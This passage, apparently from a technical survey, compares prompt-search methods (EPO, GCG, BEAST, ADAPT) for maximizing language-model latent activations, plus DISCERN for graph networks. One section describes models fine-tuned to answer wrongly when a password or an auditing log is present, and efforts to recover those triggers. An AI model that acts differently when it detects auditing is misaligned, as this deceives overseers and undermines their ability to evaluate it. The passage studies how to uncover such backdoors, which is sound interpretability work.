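| "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." | −0.11 | 24.8 | 3.21 | −32.2 | −3.32 | −0.43 |
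| "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m" | 3.02 | 61.9 | 4.13 | −38.2 | −1.11 | 2.61 |
| "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m" | 4.59 | 1,559 | 7.35 | −68.9 | −2.76 | 3.85 |

Of these three prompts, the one ending in "best." ranks first when $\lambda$ is 10, although it doesn't activate the neuron at all. The one ending in "surprise m" ranks first when $\lambda$ is 1, and the one about poker ranks first when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

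The run produced four more prompts, and two of them would score better than the ones selected for $\lambda = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. One is "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m", which has an activation of 2.27 and a perplexity of 28.9. It differs from the prompt with an activation of −0.11 only in that it ends with "m" instead of a full stop. All six prompts with a positive activation end in "m", so this token, or the model's prediction of what follows it, seems to strongly affect the neuron's activation. This would have been much harder to notice from the poker prompt alone.

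The seven prompts form a Pareto frontier, meaning none of them has both a higher activation and a lower perplexity than another. EPO returns the whole frontier so the researcher can choose a balance between activation and perplexity afterwards.

$\lambda$ has to suit the scale of the activations. If all the activations in the table were ten times higher, a $\lambda$ of 1 would pick the poker prompt. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings are for targets on about the same scale as cross-entropy. They also found that shortening the shortlists made the search converge faster, but on much less fluent prompts. They suggest starting with short shortlists and lengthening them during the run.

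EPO also restarts every 30 iterations. It draws a $\lambda$ at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt with the best score for that value, and discards the other seven. This makes the frontier much worse at first, but the frontier usually recovers substantially within ten iterations. A full run has 300 iterations, so it tests 76,800 children. This took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

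### How well EPO works

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" to see how consistent the results were. The highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. A single run can therefore end well below an activation of 5, the level above which the neuron responds mainly to such phrases.

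They also compared EPO with dataset scanning on 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. The scans covered 100 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. EPO found higher activations than scanning when there was no limit on cross-entropy. When EPO's prompts were limited to those with a cross-entropy below 6, scanning found slightly higher activations, though the two distributions were broadly similar.

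EPO did better relative to scanning on the "example" neuron than on random directions, even though the neuron's scan covered five times as much text. This may be because the neuron's results combine 60 runs. Random directions may also be harder targets, since there is no reason to expect any short phrase to match one. Either way, the experiment suggests that much of EPO's advantage in activation comes from text that is less predictable than human writing.

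High activations don't always lead to an explanation. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO found prompts with higher activations than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6. These prompts included words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", as well as list numbers and the word "depending". The researchers couldn't work out what these have in common.

Token swaps also help interpret a prompt that EPO has found. For each position, Thompson and colleagues took 32 alternatives from the gradient's shortlist and measured how far each one lowered the activation. If even the best alternative lowers it a lot, the neuron depends on that exact token. If only some alternatives lower it a lot, several tokens would work equally well. For a neuron in layer 2, the tokens near the end of the prompt mattered most, while a neuron in layer 17 depended more on earlier context.

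### Why single swaps get stuck

The 60 runs differed so much because the search often reaches a prompt that no single swap improves, although a much better prompt exists. One common cause is a word that consists of two tokens. Suppose that a latent responds to "rainbow", that the prompt contains "sunflower", and that the model splits these words into "rain" and "bow", and "sun" and "flower". Some plausible scores are:

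| Word in the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sunflower | 0 | 3.7 | −3.7 | −0.37 |
| rainflower | 0.2 | 4.6 | −4.4 | −0.26 |
| sunbow | 0.1 | 4.8 | −4.7 | −0.38 |
| rainbow | 5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.63 |

With a $\lambda$ of 1, both single swaps towards "rainbow" lower the score. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, "rainflower" scores slightly higher than "sunflower", and one more swap gives "rainbow", which has the highest score for every $\lambda$. This is one way a population with different values of $\lambda$ can help, but it works only if "rain" alone activates the latent a little. If only the whole word activates the latent, "rainflower" scores lower than "sunflower" for any positive $\lambda$.

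The results also depend heavily on chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts, on 50 latents that were mostly hard to activate. The three runs from each prompt differed only in their random choice of swaps, yet the best and worst results typically differed by about 20% of the highest activation in the dataset. The starting prompt mattered too. In 62% of cases, a prompt written by a language model led to a higher best activation than one made of random tokens. Running the search several times is therefore a simple precaution, though it multiplies the compute needed.

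Thompson and colleagues suggest several improvements, such as swapping two tokens at once, allowing insertions and deletions, and averaging the gradient over several similar prompts. Double swaps would solve the "rainbow" problem in principle, but a 12-token prompt has about $1.65 \times 10^{11}$ of them with a vocabulary of 50,000. The search would need good guesses about which tokens belong together, and language models could supply them.

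### Help from language models

Graham and colleagues developed two versions of EPO that use a second model to change many tokens at once. In EPO-Assist, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o receives the current prompts, ranked by activation, every 50 iterations and writes new ones. It is instructed to write grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts and more varied prompts based on different guesses about what activates the latent. The new prompts join the population, and EPO continues to swap their tokens.

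EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a text diffusion model that fills in missing tokens and can use the words on both sides of a gap. Every 15 iterations, the method keeps the 25% of tokens with the highest activations, keeps each of the others with a probability of 25%, and has LLaDA rewrite the rest. In a prompt of 36 tokens, it keeps about 16 and rewrites about 20. This preserves the tokens that activate the latent most and makes the text around them more natural.

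Neither addition slows the search much. An iteration of EPO takes about 1.05 seconds, a call to LLaDA 0.55 seconds and a call to GPT-4o 6.8 seconds. Because the models are not called at every iteration, LLaDA adds about 3.5% to the running time and GPT-4o about 13%.

### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues built a benchmark called ContextBench to compare these methods. Its main task is to activate 205 SAE latents from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the latents by hand to vary in three ways: how often a latent is active, how many different words activate it, and whether it responds to single tokens or longer passages. They divided each property into three levels and included latents for all 27 combinations.

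A prompt counts only if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes very predictable text, which often just repeats a word. On 80 sentences from another of the benchmark's tasks, people's fluency ratings closely followed cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.94. However, the upper limit is generous. It allows a perplexity of about 8,100, so the poker prompt would count as fluent enough.

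The published win rates cover the 102 latents from Gemma. The researchers ran EPO from three random starting texts for each latent and scored each prompt by its largest activation. They compared the results with top dataset examples and with prompts that GPT-4o wrote on its own, given the dataset examples and a short description of the latent. Each figure below is the percentage of latents for which the method in that row reached a higher activation.

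| Method | Against EPO | Against GPT-4o | Against dataset examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPO | – | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

All three versions of EPO clearly beat GPT-4o, but the comparison is uneven. EPO measures the activations of thousands of prompts, while GPT-4o wrote about six per latent and got no feedback on how well they worked. Only 75 latents had a GPT-4o prompt within the cross-entropy limits, probably because much of its text was too predictable, and the percentages seem to leave out the other latents. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models. The result therefore shows that measuring activations is useful, but not how well a strong language model would do with the same feedback.

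The improvements over ordinary EPO are smaller. EPO-Inpainting won on 60% of latents and lost on 37%, and the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist won on 57% and lost on 38%, with an interval from 47.4% to 66.3%. Both probably help, but the evidence for EPO-Assist is weaker.

Graham and colleagues also report activations relative to the highest one in the dataset. The average was 3.1 for EPO, 3.8 for EPO-Inpainting and 0.45 for GPT-4o. These ratios need some caution. One dataset example scored 35, when none should exceed 1, so some of the reference values must be too low. This doesn't affect the win rates, because they compare methods on the same latent, where both activations have the same reference value.

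The prompts helped clarify what two latents respond to. Dataset examples suggested that one responds to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. The Neuronpedia description of the other was misleading, and GPT-4o wrote prompts that fitted the description but hardly activated the latent. The EPO prompts showed that this latent responds mostly to the number "1".

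GPT-4o did much better on a task where it was told the goal. The benchmark includes short stories in which the method may rewrite one sentence to change the word that a language model predicts later. In a story about a hike, for example, EPO changed the sentence about preparations to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", so that the hiker would end up injured instead of triumphant. GPT-4o, which was told the desired word, beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. Some of EPO's solutions relied on wordplay. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 68.8%, even though GPT-4o wasn't told the desired word when helping EPO. A language model can evidently write better text than a token search when someone can state the goal in words, but for most latents the researcher is still trying to find out what the goal is.

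### Triggers of several tokens

Another task in ContextBench tests how a search performs when it gets no credit for a partial solution. The researchers fine-tuned three language models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password. The passwords were "flower" (one token), "blooming flower" (two tokens) and "lovely blooming flower" (three tokens), one for each model. EPO then searched for text that made wrong answers more likely, and succeeded if it found the password.

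| Method | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPO | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

With about 50 prompts per method, the difference between 5.1% and 2.5% is one or two prompts, so it isn't good evidence that EPO is better at this. One-token passwords are easier to find than longer ones because the search needs only one lucky swap, and at any position one token in the vocabulary is right. If a two-token password has no effect until it is complete, adding "blooming" or "flower" alone doesn't raise the score, so there is no reason to keep either. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random pair of tokens has a one in 2.5 billion chance of being right.

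Favoring fluent text doesn't help much with this. It makes "blooming flower" more likely than two unrelated words, but thousands of other phrases are just as fluent.

Changing what EPO maximizes can give the search the guidance it lacks. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned another model to answer wrongly when a system log in the prompt indicated that someone was auditing it. When EPO searched for text that made wrong answers more likely, it never found such a log. The researchers then trained a linear probe to find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. When EPO maximized the activation of this direction, its prompts were much closer to the real trigger and caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

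The search method was the same, so the failure was at least partly due to the target. A direction inside the model can respond a little to text that is only partly right, which gives the search something to improve. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the probe wouldn't help someone who doesn't yet know the trigger. An SAE latent could replace the probe without such examples, but only if the SAE has learned a latent that responds to the trigger and the researcher can identify it.

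## Beam search for text

A search can build a prompt from left to right instead of swapping tokens in a complete one. A language model suggests possibilities for each next token, which tends to produce fluent text without a fluency penalty, and the search doesn't need gradients. The hard part is choosing which of the many possible beginnings to continue.

### The search tree

The possible prompts form a tree. Its root is the empty text, each node is a partial text, and each branch adds one token. For example, "hot" branches to "hot dog", "hot water" and every other text that adds one token to "hot".

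According to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma 2 models have a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. The tree therefore contains about $6.6 \times 10^{10}$ two-token texts and $1.2 \times 10^{54}$ ten-token texts. A computer that tested a billion texts per second would need about $4 \times 10^{37}$ years to test all the ten-token texts. Even if each node had only 32 branches, the tree would contain $32^{10}$, or about $10^{15}$, ten-token texts.

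Greedy search, at the other extreme, keeps only the best continuation at each step. This is fast, but the best beginning doesn't always lead to the best text. In an example from *Beam Search*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the goal is to find the most probable text. Always taking the most probable token gives a text with probability 0.048, while taking the second most probable token at the second step gives one with probability 0.054.

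### Keeping several beginnings

Beam search, which goes back to Lowerre's 1976 work on speech recognition, keeps a fixed-size set of partial texts, called the beam. At each step it extends every text in the beam in several ways, scores the results and keeps the best ones.

Suppose that a latent responds to bread, that the beam holds two texts, and that the search tries three continuations of each:

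| Step | Text in the beam | Next tokens, with the resulting activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | hot | dog 1.5, cross 0.6, water 0.1 |
| 1 | fresh | garlic 1.0, air 0, start 0 |
| 2 | hot dog | stand 0.5, with 0.4, and 0.2 |
| 2 | fresh garlic | bread 5.0, and 0.8, cloves 0.3 |

After the first step, the beam holds "hot dog" and "fresh garlic". After the second, it holds "fresh garlic bread" and "fresh garlic and". Greedy search would have kept only "hot dog" and never tried "fresh garlic bread". But beam search can also miss good phrases. It discarded "hot cross" after the first step, so it never tried "hot cross buns", which might have had an activation of 6.

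Discarding partial texts works well only if their scores predict how good the finished texts will be. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this generally held in a related search for a readable system prompt that gives a model a low training loss on a set of data. In each of 12 rounds, the search samples 16 one-sentence continuations of each of the four prompts it keeps, so it tests at most 768 prompts. Whole sentences may be easier to judge than single tokens because they already mean something.

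With single tokens, the language model's suggestions partly make up for this. For a latent that responds to "rainbow", a swap search may have to pass through "rainflower". A beam search only needs to keep "rain" for one step, after which the language model is quite likely to suggest "bow".

The example also shows a loss of variety, since both final texts begin with "fresh garlic" and any further steps would only explore variations on that beginning. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) divides the beam into groups and penalizes each group for resembling the earlier ones. Without the penalty, every group would return the same texts. The method in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) instead generates more continuations than it needs and draws the candidates from them at random, so that repeated searches find different prompts.

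### Realism without a penalty

Ordinary beam search looks for the most probable text. One run of a language model gives the probability of every possible next token, so the search can rank all continuations at once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that this concentrates the search on a narrow range of highly probable texts.

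Activations take more work to compute, because finding a latent's activation on "hot dog" requires running the model on "hot dog". With 128 texts in the beam, trying every next token would take about 33 million runs per step. The search therefore tries only a few continuations, sampled from the language model's predictions.

BEAST, which its developers designed in 2024 for attacks on language models, is a search of this kind. When Cardoso and colleagues applied it to SAE latents, each step worked as follows:

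1. For each of the 128 prompts in the beam, sample 32 next tokens from the model's predictions.
2. Run the model on the 4,096 extended prompts.
3. Keep the 128 prompts with the highest activations.

The runs in the second step also produce the predictions for the next round of sampling. A search for ten-token prompts tests about 41,000 prompts without backpropagation.

BEAST uses top-$k$ sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

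$$P'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in \text{top } k} P(u)} & \text{if } v \text{ is among the } k \text{ most probable tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ after the text so far. The sampling already favours plausible text, so the score contains only the activation and there is no weight $\lambda$ to choose.

Sampling also rules out some texts completely. After "The cat sat on the", the search may try "mat" or "floor", but if "quantum" isn't among the top $k$ tokens, it can't be appended, however strongly it would activate the latent. The search can find the misspelling "exmaple", which EPO found for the "example" neuron, only if the model ranks each of its tokens highly enough. Sampling is therefore a poor choice for finding odd triggers.

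In other cases, sampling can let through tokens that fit the text badly. Because $k$ is fixed, the top $k$ can include such tokens when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A wide beam also makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn. Suppose a token is among the top $k$ but has a probability of only 0.01% after every text in the beam. If the draws are independent, the 32 draws for one text will include it 0.3% of the time, but the 4,096 draws for the whole beam will include it about a third of the time. If the token activates the latent strongly, the search will then keep it. Widening the beam can therefore raise the activation but make the text less fluent, much as lowering $\lambda$ does in EPO.

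### Why appending isn't enough

Cardoso and colleagues score a prompt by the activation at its last position, so a search that can only append ends up repeating a latent's trigger word, as in "foo foo foo". Sampling from the language model doesn't prevent this, because language models tend to predict a word again after it has appeared several times in a row.

Scoring a text by its largest activation would remove the reward for repetition, but the search would still be stuck. Only a better context before the trigger word could raise the activation on that word, and appending can't change that context.

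Cardoso and colleagues therefore let their own method, ADAPT, also insert tokens in the middle of the text. It picks a random position and samples a token from the model's predictions for that position. If a latent responds to "buns", inserting "cross" into "hot buns" gives "hot cross buns", which still ends in the trigger word but has a better context. However, the predictions depend only on the text before the gap, so insertions are less likely than appended tokens to keep the text fluent. After "hot", for example, the model may well predict "water", which would give "hot water buns".

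### How ADAPT works

ADAPT uses beam search to find good starting prompts and then improves them with token swaps:

1. Start from 5,000 texts of one token each, and run three separate beam searches with different starting texts. Each search both appends and inserts tokens.
2. Collect the best prompts from all steps of these searches, and assign each prompt to the group of the search that found it.
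3. Choose at random between gradient-guided and model-sampled swaps, and use them to make 32 new versions of each prompt.
4. Run the model on the new versions, and score each one by its activation minus a fluency penalty.
5. Select the prompts for the next round, and return to step 3 until there have been 25 rounds.

Gradient-guided swaps are the same as in GCG. A model-sampled swap replaces a token with one drawn from the language model's predictions for that position. In later work on EPO, Thompson and Sklar had already added such swaps, along with insertions and deletions. Model-sampled swaps need no gradient, so ADAPT can keep 20 prompts for a round of them, compared with 10 for a gradient-guided round. Some prompts from the beam searches have fewer than the intended ten tokens. In model-sampled rounds, ADAPT inserts tokens into these prompts instead of swapping them.

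Step 5 reserves two places for each group's best prompts so far. The remaining places go to the prompts that improve most on their own group's previous best. For example, if one group's best activation rises from 9 to 9.5 and another's rises from 3 to 5, the second group has priority. No group can take more than twice its equal share of the remaining places.

These rules keep all three groups in the search, whereas in EPO the descendants of one good prompt can replace all the others. Unlike *Diverse Beam Search*, ADAPT has no penalty for similarity between groups. It relies on different starting texts and random sampling to keep them apart, so two groups could still arrive at the same prompt. If the groups arrive at different prompts, the researcher gets several independent examples of text that activates the latent. ADAPT can also merge the groups after a chosen round, so that all prompts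 compete with each other.

The weight of the fluency penalty rises during the search. In round $t$ it is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

and the score of a prompt $x$ is

$$f(x) - \lambda_t \max(0,\; C(x) - \tau)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the prompt's mean cross-entropy, as in EPO, and $\tau$ is a threshold below which there is no penalty. The weight rises fastest in round $t_{\text{mid}}$, and $s$ sets how sudden the rise is. The researchers used a maximum weight of 3. If $s$ is 0.5, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is 15 and $\tau$ is 6, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 8 loses 0.04 points in round 5, 3 points in round 15 and almost 6 points in round 25. The search can therefore find what activates the latent before the fluency penalty becomes large. The researchers had found that a constant penalty lowered the activations GCG reached.

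### The test on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. They chose the latents to vary in how often they are active, how many different tokens activate them, and how local they are. They compared raw activations, without giving credit for fluency. The table shows the percentage of latents for which the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column.

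| Method | Against GCG | Against BEAST | Against EPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | – | – | 50.2% |

ADAPT clearly beat all three. The researchers also divided each latent's activation by its activation on its strongest dataset example, and ADAPT's average ratio was the highest or about equal to the highest in every layer. People rated ADAPT's prompts easier to interpret than GCG's.

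The reason ADAPT won is less clear. GCG tested 9,600 prompts per latent, from six starting prompts. ADAPT tested about 12,000 on average in its rounds of swaps, plus at least 8,000 in its beam searches if they ran to the full length of ten tokens. Some of its advantage over GCG may therefore come from testing more prompts, but that can't be the whole explanation, since BEAST tested about 41,000 and did worse than GCG. The researchers did not report results with ADAPT's components removed one at a time, so we don't know how much the separate groups, the insertions and the two kinds of swaps each contributed.

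The test also put EPO at a disadvantage. With a population of six prompts and 50 iterations, it could try only 9,600 new prompts, compared with 76,800 in the experiments by Thompson and colleagues. Much of its search also went toward fluency, which the test didn't measure, so the poor result doesn't show that EPO is bad at finding fluent prompts. Cardoso and colleagues point out that EPO's prompts tend to become variations on a single prompt, while their version of GCG reports the best of six independent searches.

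All the latents came from one small model, and the researchers propose testing other models and other kinds of latents next.

### How reliable is the gradient?

ADAPT uses the gradient in only about half of its rounds because Cardoso and colleagues had found the gradient's estimates to be noisy. To measure the noise, they revisited the most and least successful of GCG's six searches for each of 50 latents. At the prompts along each search, they tried 64 swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and 64 sampled from the model's predictions, and recorded which swaps raised the activation.

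Among the gradient's candidates, helpful swaps were almost equally common at all ranks, whereas accurate estimates would have put most of them near the top. The top ranks still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because they included some of the largest gains.

The gradient still seems useful for drawing up a shortlist of tokens, but the order within the shortlist means little. The top 1,024 tokens are only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so all of them rank high by gradient. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the helpful ones had good ranks than bad ones.

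The shortlist also leaves out many good swaps. Helpful tokens sampled from the model's predictions often ranked near the middle, and a second cluster ranked at the very bottom. Most of those at the bottom were punctuation or formatting, which GCG would almost never try. This is the best evidence for combining the two kinds of swaps.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, attribute the noise to the distance between the embeddings of the old and new tokens. They were searching for glitch tokens, which a language model fails to repeat when asked to. Their method starts from one token and uses the gradient to estimate how uncertain the model would be about each of the 32 tokens with the most similar embeddings. It then tests the eight with the highest estimates and moves to the best of them. The method generally found fewer glitch tokens when it considered more than 32 neighbours.

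This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Earlier work had found that glitch tokens have similar embeddings, so a search that stays close to one may find others for that reason alone. Staying close could even hinder activation maximization, as with the BERT neuron that responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings.

GCG's results also depend on chance. Its searches from the same starting prompt often ended with quite different activations, so a low result may only reflect unlucky early steps. ADAPT uses separate groups to guard against this.

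GCG and BEAST also tended to fail on different latents, and for a considerable share of latents only one of the two succeeded. Cardoso and colleagues counted a search as successful if its prompt reached roughly the top five among the latent's dataset examples. GCG did better in the early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. A likely reason is that early latents often respond to particular tokens, and GCG can use the gradient to find these in the whole vocabulary even if they are unusual in that position. Later latents tend to depend more on context, which a language model is good at supplying, and the gradient has to pass through more layers to reach the input. ADAPT failed on very few of the latents where GCG succeeded.

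## Monte Carlo tree search for realistic graphs

A graph, like a text, can't change gradually, because two atoms in a molecule either share a bond or don't. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues therefore designed DISCERN to build a graph one edge at a time. To illustrate each activation rule, it searches for a small, realistic graph whose central node activates the rule's units.

DISCERN builds graphs using Monte Carlo tree search. The possible graphs form a tree in which each branch adds an edge. To score a partial graph, the search completes it at random many times and averages the scores of the finished graphs. It uses these averages to choose which partial graphs to develop. Beam search would instead score the partial graphs directly and discard all but the best.

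The tree is far too large to search completely. *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, a shorter paper on DISCERN by Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, puts the number of possible next edges at $V \times (V + T)$ for a graph with $V$ nodes and $T$ types of node. The new edge can start at any node and end at another existing node or at a new node of any type. With ten types of atom, this gives 11 options for a single atom, 24 for two and 39 for three. There are therefore about 10,000 ways to add the first three edges, but a run of DISCERN has only 5,000 iterations.

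### One iteration of the search

For every graph in the tree, the program stores the number of visits and the total of all scores from its completions. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Start at the root and keep moving to the most promising child, until reaching a graph that has no children in the tree yet.
2. If the search has visited this graph before, add all its possible children to the tree and move to the first of them.
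3. Add random edges until the graph is finished, and score the result.
4. Add this score to the total of every graph on the path back to the root, and add one to their visits.

The program also remembers the best finished graph so far and returns it at the end.

In the first step, the search has to balance two aims. It should return to beginnings that have scored well, but it should also try those it knows little about. DISCERN uses a standard formula for this, called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"):

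$$\text{UCB1}(t) = \frac{M_t}{n_t} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N_t}{n_t}}$$

Here $M_t$ is the total score of child $t$, $n_t$ is its number of visits and $N_t$ is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is the child's average score, and the second is a bonus for children with few visits. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus. If $c$ is too large, the search becomes almost random, and if it is too small, the search may settle on the first decent graph it finds. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues set $c$ to 0.5.

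Suppose that the search has visited the parent five times. One child has a total of 6 from four visits, and the other has a total of 2 from one visit:

$$\frac{6}{4} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log 5}{4}} \approx 1.82 \qquad\qquad \frac{2}{1} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log 5}{1}} \approx 2.63$$

The search moves to the second child. It would do so even if that child had scored only 1.2, below the first child's average of 1.5, because its UCB1 would then be 1.83.

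The bonus of a neglected child grows with each visit to its parent, so the search, unlike beam search, never permanently rules out a beginning. But the bonus grows slowly. For a child with one visit, it is 0.63 after five visits to the parent and 1.46 after 5,000. This may be too little when the score is cross-entropy, because a single inactive unit contributes about −28 if the program replaces its zero with, for example, $10^{-12}$. A child whose first random completion misses one unit may therefore never get a second visit.

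UCB1 also favours beginnings with a good average, while the goal is to find a single excellent graph. Suppose that all completions of one beginning score −2, and that completions of another score −4 nine times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise. The second beginning averages −3.65, so the search will mostly develop the first, although the best graph starts from the second.

### Which graphs the search can build

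A graph is finished when it has more than six nodes, more than ten edges, or a diameter greater than the rule's layer number. The diameter is the longest distance between any two nodes. Taken literally, the diameter limit would end the search very early for rules in layer 1, since a central atom with two neighbours already has a diameter of 2. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues may mean the distance from the centre, which would make more sense because nodes further from the centre than the layer number have little or no effect on its activations.

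Their pseudocode scores the finished graph, which has just exceeded one of the limits, but returns the graph as it was before the last edge was added. If the program does the same, readers see a slightly different graph from the one that was scored.

The search may add an edge only if it leaves the inner part of the graph unchanged. A new edge must not bring any node closer to the centre. Let $r$ be the distance from the centre to the furthest node. The search may connect two existing nodes only if both are at least $r - 1$ steps from the centre, and it may attach a new node only to a node at least that far out.

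For example, suppose the centre is a nitrogen atom bonded to a carbon, which is bonded to a second carbon. The furthest atom is two steps from the centre, so a new atom can attach to either carbon but not to the nitrogen. If the nitrogen needs two hydrogens to activate the rule, the search has to add them before it adds the second carbon.

This greatly reduces the number of branches, and the search wastes less time building the same graph in different orders. It also makes the average score more informative, because graphs that share a beginning share everything near the centre. However, later edges can't correct a mistake near the centre, so the search has to go back to an earlier branch.

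### The realism factor

A graph can match a rule well and still look nothing like the dataset. DISCERN therefore scores how realistic each graph is, based on which types of node share an edge and how many neighbours each node has (its degree):

$$\text{Realism}(g) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v) \in E} \log P_{u,v} \;+\; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u \in V} \log D_u$$

The first term is an average over the graph's edges, where $P_{u,v}$ is the probability that an edge in the dataset joins nodes of the same types as $u$ and $v$. The second term is an average over the graph's nodes, where $D_u$ measures how usual the degree of node $u$ is for its type.

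$D_u$ is an adjusted version of the share of nodes with that degree. The adjustment is needed because DISCERN builds fragments of molecules, and an atom at the edge of a fragment may lack some of its usual neighbours. To avoid penalizing this, the method adds to each degree's share a fraction of the combined probability of all higher degrees. The fraction is a half for degree 1 and a quarter for degree 2. The method then rescales the values to add up to 1.

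Suppose that 10% of the bonds in a dataset join oxygen and hydrogen. Suppose also that 40% of oxygen atoms have one neighbour and 60% have two, while 99.9% of hydrogen atoms have one neighbour and 0.1% have two, perhaps because of errors in the data. For oxygen, the value for degree 1 is $0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7$ and the value for degree 2 is 0.6, which become 0.54 and 0.46 after rescaling. The values for hydrogen hardly change.

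We can now compare two fragments of three atoms. The first is water, and the second is a hydrogen atom between two oxygens:

| Fragment | Edge term | Degree term | Realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H–O–H | −2.30 | −0.26 | −2.56 |
| O–H–O | −2.30 | −2.72 | −5.02 |

The edge term can't distinguish the two fragments, because both contain only oxygen-hydrogen bonds. The degree term penalizes the second fragment because it contains a hydrogen with two bonds.

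The search maximizes a weighted average of the match and the realism:

$$\text{Score}(g) = \beta \cdot m(g) + (1 - \beta) \cdot \text{Realism}(g)$$

Here $m$ is one of the three matching scores (cosine, cross-entropy or relative cross-entropy), and $\beta$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. If the two fragments match the rule equally well, the search ranks water higher. But if the cross-entropy with the rule is −3.5 for water and −0.5 for O–H–O, the combined scores are −3.03 and −2.76, so the search ranks the impossible fragment higher. This couldn't happen with cosine, because it only ranges from 0 to 1 and can't offset a difference of 2.46 in realism.

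### A hydrogen atom with two bonds

DISCERN did produce this fault for one rule closely linked to mutations, where the best graphs under cross-entropy and relative cross-entropy contained a hydrogen atom bonded to two carbons. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point this out and add that the graph becomes realistic if one duplicates the hydrogen and gives each carbon its own.

The corrected version may not activate the GNN much more strongly. In the first layer, each carbon receives information only from its own neighbours, and it has a hydrogen neighbour whether or not that hydrogen is shared. Sharing the hydrogen also saves a node, which helps because a graph can have only about six.

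The degree term should still have discouraged such a graph, but it is an average, so the penalty shrinks as the graph grows. With the numbers above, a hydrogen with two bonds lowers the realism of a three-atom graph by about 2.3 points but that of a six-atom graph by only 1.15, and $\beta$ halves both penalties. If no hydrogen in the dataset had two bonds, the penalty would be infinite, unless the program replaces zeros here too.

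A simpler explanation may be that the researchers added the degree term later and kept the old picture. *What Does My GNN Really Capture?* shows the same graph with the same score, but describes a realism factor that depends only on which types of node share an edge. However, this shorter paper may just have left out the degree term.

Even with the degree term, the factor depends only on individual edges and nodes. A ring of three carbons gets the same realism as a ring of six, even though rings of three are rare in organic molecules and rings of six are very common. This is because, in both rings, every edge joins two carbons and every carbon has two neighbours. The factor also doesn't depend on whether a bond is single or double.

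### How well the graphs match their rules

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested DISCERN on 276 rules from GNNs trained on six datasets. Five of the datasets contain real molecules, including proteins, and the sixth, BA2, is the synthetic dataset of rings and houses. Running 5,000 iterations took 20 to 50 seconds per rule, and took longest for the deepest layers.

They compared DISCERN with three other methods. The simplest keeps only the random completions and generates 250 of them. XGNN++ is their adaptation of *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020), which trained a neural network to build graphs edge by edge. XGNN++ maximizes the same matching scores as DISCERN and could run the GNN 5,000 times.

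DISC-GSPAN doesn't generate graphs. It searches the real neighbourhoods of nodes for subgraphs that are common where the rule is active and rare elsewhere. The score for a subgraph $s$, known as weighted relative accuracy, is

$$\text{WRAcc}(s) = P(s)\,\left[P(\text{active} \mid s) - P(\text{active})\right]$$

Suppose the rule is active in half of 1,000 neighbourhoods. If a subgraph occurs in 300 of them and the rule is active in 250 of those, the score is $0.3 \times (0.83 - 0.5) = 0.1$. The score can't exceed 0.25, and the best subgraphs for two mutation rules reached 0.12 and 0.14.

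The table shows the average distance between the GNN's activations for each method's best graph and the rule, which is written as a vector of ones and zeros. Lower distances are better. For XGNN++, the table shows the best of three versions.

| Method | DD | Aids | Mutagen | BBBP | Proteins | BA2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random completions | 4.18 | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.34 | 5.32 | 6.59 |
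| XGNN++ | 4.09 | 3.97 | 4.46 | 4.15 | 5.15 | 5.58 |
| DISC-GSPAN | 3.52 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.47 | – | – |
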